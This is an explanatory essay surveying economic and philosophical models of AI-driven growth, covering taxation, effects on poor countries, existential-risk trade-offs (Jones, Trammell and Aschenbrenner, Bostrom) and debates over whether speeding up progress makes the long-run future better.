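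Other taxes might do less damage. Albrecht cites the economist Basil Halperin's point that governments could tax consumption or land. In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue shared equally among everyone, would not discourage saving in a fully automated economy. But it would not stop ownership from becoming concentrated, and they worry about the political power that comes with it. Taxes on land and other natural resources can't raise more than those resources earn, currently about 5% of income. In the tenfold example, 5% of income would still be 50, enough to double workers' income.

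### Countries that own little capital

A government can tax the winners in its own country to help the losers, but no institution can do this between countries on a large scale. *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) gives this as the main reason poor countries could end up worse off. Many of them export raw materials or goods that take a lot of labour to make. If AI reduces demand for both, their export prices fall relative to the price of what they import. A country whose export prices halved would have to sell twice as much to buy the same imports.

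Automation could also end the catch-up growth of recent decades, because foreign equipment and methods would no longer require a poor country's workers. Trammell and Patel expect countries' relative incomes to stay roughly in proportion to their starting capital per person. Natural resources would help some countries, as oil has helped Gulf states attract data centres. But foreigners own much of the developing world's resources, including about half of South Africa's.

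Investors might still build automated factories in poor countries, but GDP would then be a poor measure of local incomes. If foreigners owned all the capital in the tenfold economy, output would be 1,000 but residents would earn only 50. A 10% tax on the factories' income would bring in another 95. But the less a factory needs local workers, the more easily its owners can build the next one where taxes are lower. Trammell and Patel estimate that if capital earns 5% a year, a low-tax country would take around a decade to build up twice the capital stock of a high-tax one as new investment shifts toward it. At a return of 100%, it would take no more than a year.

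Poor countries would also benefit as consumers, since AI could make medical advice, teaching and manufactured goods much cheaper. It is unclear whether cheaper goods would make up for lost export income, and the answer probably differs by country. Korinek and Stiglitz see opportunities for these countries in farming and services, and think China may already have changed enough to be among the winners. They recommend a global minimum tax on capital, rules that let countries tax digital sales within their borders, and patent laws better suited to poor countries.

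## Faster growth weighed against the risk of catastrophe

Many AI researchers think that AI able to transform the economy might also cause human extinction. The risk of extinction, or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, is called existential risk. No amount of money could compensate people for such a loss, so societies have to decide how much of this risk they would accept in return for faster growth. Both the benefits and the danger are probably largest if AI becomes very capable.

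### How long to run a dangerous technology

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines a society that can use an AI to make consumption per person grow at rate g. Each year of use also brings a chance m that everyone dies. After T years, consumption c is e^(gT) times today's level, and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−mT). The society chooses T and, if it survives, keeps the higher consumption forever. For simplicity, Jones lets all the growth and danger arrive at once.

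The society wants to make e^(−mT) × u(c) as large as possible. Another year of use costs it m × u(c), because it risks losing everything it has. The benefit is g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the value of one more unit of consumption. It should stop when the two are equal, which gives

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/m

Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States today is worth about 6 years of consumption, based on a value of $250,000 for a year of life and average consumption of $40,000. An AI that adds 10% a year to consumption is therefore worth switching on only if the yearly risk of catastrophe is below 10%/6, or about 1.7%.

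As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption. With the utility function from Hall and Jones, and b set so that a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption today, the value is 6 + ln c under logarithmic utility and 7c − 1 when η is 2. If g is 10% and m is 1%, the society stops when this value reaches 10.

| Utility curve | Consumption when the society stops | Years of use | Total chance of extinction |
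|---|---|---|---|
| η = 1 (logarithmic) | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| η = 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| η = 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

All three societies value a year of life equally today, but they differ in how much they value further growth. Under logarithmic utility, each further doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last, so the society keeps accepting the risk for decades. When η is 2, further doublings quickly lose value, and people soon have more to lose than to gain. Even with growth of 30% a year, this society would stop after about five years, at a total risk of 5%. At the same growth rate, the logarithmic society would continue for 80 years and accept a 55% chance of extinction.

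If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, none of these societies switches the AI on. Jones made up both figures, so no one can use his model to decide whether to proceed. But it shows that a small disagreement about the risk can reverse the decision.

The model also implies that rich and poor people should disagree about how much risk to accept. When η is 2, someone with half of average US consumption values a year of life at 2.5 years of their own consumption, and would accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 4% for growth of 10%. Someone with twice the average would accept less than 0.8%. But extinction would affect everyone, so people can't each choose their own level of risk.

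### When AI also saves lives

In a second version of the model, the society faces a single decision. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year, but there is a one-time chance that everyone dies immediately. The highest acceptable chance is

cut-off = 1 − (welfare without AI / welfare with AI)

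When η is 2, welfare is

W = 7/R − 1/(R + g)

R is the annual rate at which future welfare is discounted. It equals the yearly death rate plus 1% for pure time preference, after allowing for births. The first term of the welfare formula is what welfare would be if consumption were unlimited, and the second is the loss from consumption being finite.

Without AI, W is 350 − 25 = 325. Growth of 10% raises W to about 342, which gives a cut-off of 4.9%. A singularity that delivered infinite consumption at once would remove the second term, but W would rise only to 350 and the cut-off to 7.1%.

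If AI also halves the death rate, life expectancy doubles to 200 years. R then falls from 2% to 1.5%, the first term rises to 467, and the cut-off rises to 29%. Most of this increase comes from the longer lives. If AI halved the death rate without raising growth, the cut-off would still be about 26%.

| What AI brings if it goes well | Cut-off, η = 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | Cut-off, η = 2 | Cut-off, η = 3 |
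|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

Once AI can prevent deaths as well as cause them, the society is weighing lives saved against lives lost, so the shape of the utility curve matters much less.

Happiness surveys seem to fit the logarithmic curve better than one with a ceiling. But exactly logarithmic utility implies that a society should take any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption, which few people would accept. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that economists usually assume an η above 1. Surveys cover ordinary differences in income, so they are weak evidence about gambles of this size.

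There are also reasons to be cautious about the high cut-offs in the lower half of the table. Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people think extinction is much worse, and counting it that way would lower every cut-off. And if a less dangerous AI could produce the same medical advances, longer lives would be no reason to accept the risk of a more dangerous one.

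Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption and η at 2, a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't affect mortality, because more future welfare is at stake. If AI halves mortality, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. The acceptable risk rises in this case because Jones picks a discount rate that falls almost to zero once people live longer, while the population keeps growing. In a simpler case with a fixed number of births and no discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of at most 50%.

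The model also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds this option, and corrected results from August 2025 include cases in which pausing is best.

### Why harm could arrive before growth

Weak links delay the benefits of AI, but Jones argues that they may speed up the harm, because an attacker only has to break one. An AI that is superhuman at software, but no better than people at anything else, might add little to growth and still help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

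In the production function from the section on weak links, with σ at 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2%. But if attacks made software a tenth as productive, output would fall by 15%, and if they made it a hundredth as productive, output would fall by two thirds.

This changes the calculation in Jones's first model, where the acceptable yearly risk is one sixth of the growth rate that AI provides. If AI at first adds only one percentage point to yearly growth, a society should accept a yearly risk of at most about 0.17%, a tenth of the limit for 10% growth. A society could therefore face most of the danger while receiving little of the growth meant to justify it. Defenders can use AI too, so it isn't certain that harm will come first.

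Jones also worries about biological weapons, such as a virus deadlier than Ebola that takes three months to cause symptoms. Nuclear weapons have been manageable partly because few people can get one, but AI could give many more people comparable power.

### How faster growth could lower total risk

Jones treats AI as the only existential risk. But nuclear weapons already exist, and biotechnology keeps advancing, so stagnation is also dangerous. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) study how the speed of technological progress affects the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. Aschenbrenner works at Situational Awareness, an investment firm that focuses on AI.

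In one simple model, the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on the level of technology. If the yearly risks over all time add up to X, humanity's chance of surviving is e^(−X). Faster progress reduces X because people spend less time at each dangerous level.

Suppose technology has to double three times before the world becomes safe, and the yearly risk of catastrophe is 0.1% during the first doubling, 0.3% during the second and 0.1% during the third. At 2% growth, each doubling takes 35 years and the total chance of a catastrophe is about 16%. At 10% growth, each takes about seven years and the total chance is about 3.5%. The yearly risk triples after seven years instead of 35, so people in the faster economy might well think growth was making them less safe.

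If the yearly risk never falls towards zero, a catastrophe will happen eventually, however fast the economy grows. Permanent stagnation has the same result, because it keeps the yearly risk above zero forever.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's reason for expecting the risk to fall is that richer societies buy more safety. In a fuller model, A is the most that people could consume, and x is the fraction that they actually do consume. They give up the rest for safety, for example by monitoring for pandemics or banning dangerous production methods. The yearly risk is

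m = k × A^p × x^q

where k is a constant and p is above zero, so technology becomes more dangerous if x stays the same. The exponent q is larger than p, which means that a society can reduce the risk by holding consumption steady and spending all its growth on safety. Once it is worth spending anything on safety, the best policy satisfies

c^(1−η) = q × m × V

Here c is consumption (A × x) and V is the value of humanity's future. The left side is the benefit of a proportional rise in consumption, and the right side is the expected loss from the extra danger. When η is above 1, the left side shrinks as people get richer while V rises towards a ceiling, so the yearly risk m has to fall.

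Early on, people are poor enough that safety isn't worth giving up consumption for, and risk rises with technology. Later they start to give up consumption for safety, and risk falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this pattern an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the theory that pollution first rises and then falls as countries develop. In this model, safety slows consumption growth considerably. With their values of p = 1, q = 2, η = 1.5 and technology growth of 2% a year, consumption eventually grows by only 0.8% a year and the risk falls by 0.4% a year.

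With logarithmic utility, the risk falls so slowly that a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. The argument that growth brings safety therefore holds only if utility levels off as consumption rises, but this also makes the extra consumption from growth less valuable.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the yearly risk of catastrophe is 0.1% today and peaks in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points, so the benefit would disappear if the jump itself carried a 1.1% chance of catastrophe. A larger acceleration could justify more danger, but even an instant move to perfect safety would be worth a risk of at most 35%. These figures depend on inputs that they chose partly to make the example clear.

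### Where the argument can fail

The result depends heavily on whether danger comes from having a technology or from developing it. Suppose each of two experiments has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Running both in the same year is then no more dangerous than running them a decade apart, and running neither is safest. But if rushing makes each experiment more dangerous, faster progress raises the total risk.

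A simple equation combines the two sources of danger. Let s be the yearly risk from existing technology, and let new technology add a risk that rises with the square of the growth rate, g. The risk for each doubling of technology is then proportional to

(s + k g²) / g

This is lowest when the two yearly risks, s and k g², are equal. If they are equal at 2% growth, 2% is the safest rate. If new technology adds only 1/25 as much risk as existing technology at 2% growth, the safest rate is 10%. For the safest rate to be 30%, new technology would have to add only 1/225 as much risk at 2% growth. Nobody has measured this ratio for AI.

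In a December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that the safest growth rate is "typically positive and may easily be high". Above that rate, a society again has to choose between consumption and safety. *Strategy* (2026), from the business newsletter 2PM, overlooks this when it concludes from their work that slowing down doesn't reduce long-run risk.

Governments also have to respond sensibly. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 discussion of Aschenbrenner's first draft, objects that countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear their rivals, however rich they become. AI companies could face a similar problem, because a company that neglects safety gets most of the profit but bears little of the danger. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that the risk depends on market structure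 and institutions as well as the technology, because the first two affect how companies divide their resources between speed and safety.

Current spending to reduce the risk of catastrophe seems far too low. Jones values a life at $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US GDP per person. If the danger is spread over two decades, this would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year, provided that the money removed the risk. He considers $100 billion a year easy to justify. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that spending aimed specifically at existential risks was $100 million in 2020. They think this greatly understates the total effort, since it leaves out the cost of regulation and measures that people take for other reasons.

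They reply that slowing down reduces total risk only if the policy failure is severe and lasting. Competition between companies and countries could be such a failure. Faster growth also leaves governments fewer years to notice a danger and agree on rules. The model leaves out this problem because it assumes that policy adjusts at once.

Another assumption is that progress speeds up evenly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which dangerous technology advances faster while safety measures improve at the same pace as before. The acceleration then makes catastrophe certain in a world that might otherwise have survived. AI could have this effect if it made pathogens easier to design long before it made vaccines quicker to test and produce.

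People who care mainly about this century may also prefer to wait. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* argues that speeding past the peak in risk is a poor plan if the peak is very high. A yearly risk of 0.1% for a century gives about a 10% chance of catastrophe, while seven years at 5% a year would give a 30% chance, even if perfect safety followed. Crossing the peak quickly improves humanity's chance of lasting forever, but it doesn't help people who would have died of other causes before waiting became dangerous. The commenter suggests spending more on safety to lower the peak, which would help on either view. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also support targeted safety measures, and say their argument is not a case against regulating dangerous uses of technology.

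### Superintelligence and people alive today

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers only the interests of people who already exist. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on existential risk, compares developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) to a dangerous operation that a patient with heart disease must decide whether to have. He prefers this comparison to Russian roulette because, without superintelligence, everyone alive today will eventually die anyway.

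Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. Launching it raises life expectancy if

(1 − P) × 1,400 > 40

where P is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds for any P below 97%. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

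He then allows for safety research, which lowers P while people wait. Roughly speaking, the best time to launch is when

s × P = d × (1 − P)

Here, s is the yearly rate at which research reduces the risk, and d is the chance of dying of other causes within a year, about 1/40. The left side is the gain from another year of research, and the right side is the chance of missing a launch that would have succeeded. The table shows the best waiting times if people value all future years equally.

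| Yearly reduction in risk | P starts at 5% | P starts at 20% | P starts at 50% | P starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

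Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then test the system itself. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full use. But he warns that a badly designed pause could backfire, for instance by moving development into military programmes or to less careful countries.

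The best launch date also differs between people. If research reduces the risk by 10% a year, someone with 40 years left to live should want to launch once the risk falls to about 20%. That threshold is about 50% for someone with ten years left and about 14% for someone with 60. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would usually favour an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose.

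The 97% figure depends on treating 1,400 years of life as 35 times as good as 40 years. At a risk of 96%, superintelligence would raise average life expectancy to 56 years, even though it would almost certainly kill everyone at once. Someone who considers 1,400 more years only twice as good as 40 would accept a risk of at most 50%. Discounting future years by 3% a year would lower the limit from 97% to about 44%. Bostrom includes both discounting and mild risk aversion in later versions of the model, where they often lead to longer waits.

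A stronger objection is that the calculation ignores everyone who might live in the future, and much that living people care about, such as whether their children will have good lives and whether humanity will continue. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says it assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, and expects people to quote it as a vague argument for going faster. The statistician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper accelerationist and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. The label fits only partly, because under the model the best choice is to wait almost a decade if the risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year. Bostrom himself says the paper leaves out important considerations and doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

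Bostrom's case for an early launch is weaker if people can get much of the medical benefit without superintelligence. He gives the example of treatments that cut age-related decline by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for safer AI would then expose people to about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does today.

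## Whether reaching the future sooner makes it better

Moral philosophers often judge progress by its effect on the whole future. Faster growth could make life in 2050 better but the future as a whole worse, if humanity then died out sooner or settled into a bad way of living. How these effects compare depends partly on how much the distant future counts.

### Counting later people for less

Pure time preference, the ρ in the interest-rate formula, means giving a benefit less weight only because it comes later. At a rate of 1% a year, one death today matters as much as about 21,000 deaths a thousand years from now.

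A dollar next year is worth less than a dollar today because people can invest today's dollar, and because they will probably be richer next year and need an extra dollar less. Neither reason applies to wellbeing itself, since a toothache in 2126 will hurt as much as one in 2026.

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord examines the usual arguments for pure time preference. People often seem impatient about their own lives, but that may be weakness of will, and in experiments they hardly cared when a benefit to somebody else would arrive. Humanity may also die out before a distant benefit arrives. That is a good reason to give the benefit less weight, but anyone who can estimate the risk can include it directly, without assuming that later people matter less. A more technical argument is that total wellbeing over an endless future is infinite, which makes such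 futures hard to compare. Ord avoids this problem by considering only futures that eventually end.

The main argument against pure time preference is that it treats people unequally because of when they are born. In an early draft of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill write that they know of no moral philosophers and few theoretical economists who would defend it. Economists are more divided in a survey of discounting experts cited in the draft. Only 38% favoured a rate of 0.1% a year or less, and the median among the others was 1%. If wellbeing stayed constant forever, a 1% rate would make the next hundred years worth 63% of the entire future.

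### Cowen's case for growth

The economist Tyler Cowen rejects pure time preference and concludes that sustained growth should come before almost every other aim. In *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), he compares growth to a "Crusonia plant", an imaginary crop whose yield never stops. A benefit that keeps growing eventually outweighs any benefit that comes only once, if later gains count in full.

Cowen writes in an essay for Cato Unbound (2019) that two extra percentage points of growth a year would make income after 55.5 years three times what it would otherwise have been. He adds that if US growth had been one percentage point a year lower between 1870 and 1990, Americans in 1990 would have had Mexico's standard of living.

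Cowen also thinks growth avoids a standard problem in ethics, which is that most policies help some people and harm others, and people disagree about how to weigh the two. He argues that life in a much richer society is better for virtually everyone, as in Denmark today compared with Denmark in 1930, so policies that lead there need much less weighing. A review published by the Cato Institute objects that people disagree about what wealth means in Cowen's broad sense, which includes leisure and a sustainable environment. AI gives a more concrete reason for doubt, because growth in Cowen's examples raised most people's incomes, but in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario workers as a group gain almost nothing.

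Cowen would limit the pursuit of growth. He treats some human rights as absolute, and he wants growth to be sustainable, which rules out a boom that endangers civilisation. The philosopher John Rawls feared that saving for later generations would leave the first one deprived. Cowen thinks growth requires little such sacrifice, because the habits that promote it, such as working hard, saving and looking after one's family, are close to ordinary morality.

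He considers his argument weakest if progress tends to reverse, because the benefits would then be temporary. A ceiling on consumption would also weaken it, because faster growth would then mainly change when people reach the ceiling. If consumption could never exceed 1,000 times today's level, an economy growing at 2% a year would reach that limit in 349 years, and one growing at 10% in 72 years. The two would be equally rich after 349 years, so if humanity lasted a million years, they would differ for less than 0.04% of that time.

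### When the future has an end

In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024), Ord asks what would happen if everything that drives progress, including science, institutions and moral norms, advanced by a year. Quality of life has tended to rise, so people at each later date would usually be better off than without the advance. But humanity will end someday, and whether the advance makes the future better overall depends on whether that end also comes a year earlier.

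Suppose that humanity has ten years left, and that quality of life rises from 1 in the first year to 10 in the last.

| | Quality of life in each year | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 55 |
| Progress a year earlier, same end date | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 10 | 64 |
| Progress and the end both a year earlier | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 54 |

If the end date stays the same, people skip a year at level 1 and gain a year at level 10. If the end also comes a year earlier, they skip the year at level 1 and gain nothing. Ord compares the second case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song.

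Ord concludes that the value of faster progress depends on what will eventually end humanity. An asteroid or the death of the sun would come on the same date however fast people made progress. But if people destroyed themselves with a new weapon or used up a vital resource, faster progress would bring the end sooner. Historical evidence that progress has improved people's lives can't settle whether faster progress is better, because the same progress may have shortened humanity's future.

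Ord claims that the usual argument for speeding up progress has a gap, and he hopes somebody will close it. He doesn't argue that progress is bad, or that one kind of end is more likely than the other, and he accepts that progress may be better than stagnation. Greaves and MacAskill had made the same point about the end date in a footnote to their draft.

One approach is to ask how likely a fixed end date has to be for faster progress to raise the expected total. If its probability is p, moving progress forward by a year changes that total by 9p − (1 − p), which is positive when p is above 10%. In general, p has to exceed current quality of life divided by final quality of life. Ord finds this approach promising, but it works well only if life will become far better than it is now. If quality of life were already 8 and could only reach 10, p would have to be above 80%.

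A lasting increase in the speed of progress needs better odds to be worthwhile. Suppose progress in the ten-year example doubled in speed. People would pass through all ten levels in five years, for a total of 27.5. With a fixed end date, they would also have five more years at 10, which makes 77.5. If the end came after five years, they would have only the 27.5, because they would have lost half their time at every level, including the good ones. Doubling the speed is therefore a good bet only if p is above 55%.

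However, Ord notes that if a speed-up was going to happen anyway, causing it sooner only makes the same progress arrive earlier. If another company would have automated research a year later, the one-year calculation applies.

### Replies to Ord

A commenter in *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies* noticed that Ord gives later wellbeing full weight. Pure time preference, which gives later wellbeing less weight, can change the result. At a rate of 3% a year, bringing both progress and the end forward by a year slightly improves the outcome in the ten-year example, because the gains come early and the loss comes last. Ord replies that this would justify progress only if we cared less about the people who bear the loss at the end.

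Another reply is that people alive today have a stronger claim to help than people who may never exist. Faster medical research could save many people alive today, and none of them would lose anything if humanity ended a year earlier in the distant future. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, objects that such views have very implausible implications about extinction. Strict versions give no weight to the good lives that extinction would prevent. Such views also give little support for speed if extinction could come within the lifetimes of people alive today.

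Progress could also protect humanity from natural disasters, for instance by helping people deflect asteroids. But natural risks seem small. The later version of *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) cites an estimate that humanity could expect to survive at least another 87,000 years if nature were the only threat. That implies a yearly risk of at most about 1 in 87,000. Reaching full protection a year sooner would remove no more risk than that, so any larger increase in the risk from new technology would outweigh the benefit.

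Some advocates of progress argue that stagnation is dangerous because societies become unstable when they stop growing. Ord finds this plausible but points out that it supports faster growth only up to a point. If societies are most stable when they grow by 3% to 5% a year, raising growth from 2% would make them safer, but raising it above 5% might not. The argument therefore gives little support for growth of 10% or 30%.

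The end date may also depend only partly on progress. Suppose moving progress forward by a year brings the end forward by a fraction q of a year. In the ten-year example, the total changes by 9 − 10q, so moving progress forward by a year is beneficial unless it brings the end forward by more than about 11 months.

Skipping a year can also avoid that year's danger. In the table's last row, avoiding a 2% risk of immediate extinction in the first year would make up for the lost year. As in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's models, this benefit applies only to dangers that come from having a technology, not from developing it.

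*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, a Substack essay, gives a different reason to favour speed. It argues that a civilisation that destroys itself was probably small, fragile or badly governed, so its future was worth less. People should therefore plan for the more valuable futures, in which the end date is fixed and speed helps. The essay accepts that this argument fails if self-destruction is likely enough, for instance 15 times as likely as a fixed end when futures with a fixed end are only 10 times as valuable. A more serious problem is that speed may itself cause the self-destruction. If a civilisation would have survived by moving more slowly, it loses a long and valuable future by hurrying.

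### Speed compared with direction

If the future could be very large, even a short delay seems to lose an enormous amount of value. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated that if humanity could eventually settle the galaxies around our own, every second of delay would prevent more than ten trillion possible lives. Greaves and MacAskill's draft imagines that civilisation ends with 10^17 people whose lives are ten times as good as ours. One extra year in that state would be worth more than 100,000 times as much as the whole lives of everyone alive today.

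But Bostrom concluded that safety matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and people could realistically change the date of settlement only by years or decades. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

The same is true of a much smaller future. Suppose that humanity can last a million years, and that quality of life rises from 1 to 10 within a few centuries and then stays there. Quality of life summed over all those years is about 10 million.

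| Change | Effect on the total, fixed end date | Effect on the total, end moves with progress |
|---|---|---|
| Progress comes a year earlier | +9 | −1 |
| Progress comes a century earlier | at most +900 | −100 or worse |
| Risk of extinction soon falls by one in a million | +10 | +10 |
| Risk of extinction soon falls by one in 10,000 | +1,000 | +1,000 |
| Every year is 0.1% better | +10,000 | +10,000 |

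Making progress happen sooner gives people more time at the final level it reaches, but this benefit doesn't grow with the length of the future. Reducing the risk of extinction or making every later year better does more good the longer humanity lasts.

Beckstead distinguishes between speeding up development and changing its trajectory, meaning where it leads. Thomas Edison mainly sped things up, because somebody else would have invented the light bulb a little later if he hadn't. The US Constitution could easily have been a different document, and it has been hard to change since, so writing it changed the country's trajectory. Preventing extinction is the most extreme example of a trajectory change.

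Trajectory changes matter more in these calculations, but they are much harder to plan. *Past and future trajectory changes* explains that a change must last an extremely long time and must not be one that would have happened anyway. Nobody knows how to produce a 0.1% improvement, like the one in the table, that lasts a million years. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, examines the objection that effects on the far future may be so hard to predict that people should base their decisions mostly on near-term effects. If the objection is right, the direct benefits of growth over the next century deserve more weight than they have in the table.

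Speed may matter mainly through its effect on risk. Beckstead gives a rough example in which making the next century's progress in 99 years reduces the chance of extinction in a nuclear war by one in 100 million. If humanity could otherwise expect to last 10 billion years, that adds 100 expected years, far more than the one year saved. Beckstead made these numbers up, and he accepts that someone else might calculate a loss of 100 years instead. But he thinks the effects on risk are unlikely to cancel out.

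People could speed up only the safer kinds of progress, an approach called differential progress. For example, they could put defences against pandemics before research that makes pathogens easier to design, or improve institutions before building more powerful weapons. Ord is open to this but points out that if progress as a whole does harm while some parts do good, the remaining parts must do even more harm, and it might be right to delay them. Those parts could include much of technological and economic progress.

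It is also hard to know in advance which research is safe. Early nuclear physicists wanted to understand the atom, and their work led to weapons that could destroy cities. AI could make this harder, because a general-purpose system that helps develop vaccines can also help develop pathogens. Companies and governments can control how people use such a system, or fund defences first, but they can't completely separate safe progress from dangerous progress.

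### A century of change in ten years

In Ord's thought experiment, institutions and moral norms advance together with technology. AI would probably speed up technology more than it would institutions or norms. It makes the fastest progress on work whose results a computer can check, while elections, court cases and treaties might take nearly as long as they do now.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could bring about a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. To illustrate, they imagine the century after 1925 compressed into ten years. The first atomic bomb test would come about eight months after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the 13-day Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours.

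Slower problems would become urgent too. In 1974, chemists warned that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer. In 1987, after years of research and negotiation, governments agreed to limit these gases. If events had moved ten times as fast, governments would have had 16 months to reach that agreement. At that pace, a US president would see 40 years' worth of new technology in a single term, and voters would have one chance to judge the response.

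Governments learn largely by trying a rule, seeing what goes wrong and changing it. If technology moved ten times as fast but each attempt took as long as before, governments would get a tenth as many attempts for each new development. More decisions would then fall to whoever can act quickly, such as company executives and heads of government.

Some of those decisions could be very hard to reverse. Greaves and MacAskill's draft gives the example of a world government whose leaders control police and armies run by AI. It would have no foreign rivals, and its citizens would have little chance of overthrowing it, so its constitution might last indefinitely. If a few powerful countries wrote that constitution in a hurry, their interests could shape the future for a very long time. Faster growth could therefore change humanity's trajectory, even though people wanted only to reach the future sooner.

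AI could also help people decide faster, for instance by forecasting the effects of a law or finding terms that both sides of a negotiation would accept. MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to develop such uses early. They warn against leaving every problem to more capable future AI systems, because some decisions will have to be made before those systems exist. Even very good advice wouldn't remove all delays, since people need time to hear arguments, change their minds and accept a decision as legitimate.

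In the million-year example, taking ten extra years to make such decisions would lose at most 90 units. Making the rest of the future 0.001% better would add about 100, so the delay would be worthwhile if people used it to achieve even that small an improvement. But about 60 million people die each year, and faster medical progress might save some of the 600 million who would die during those ten years.
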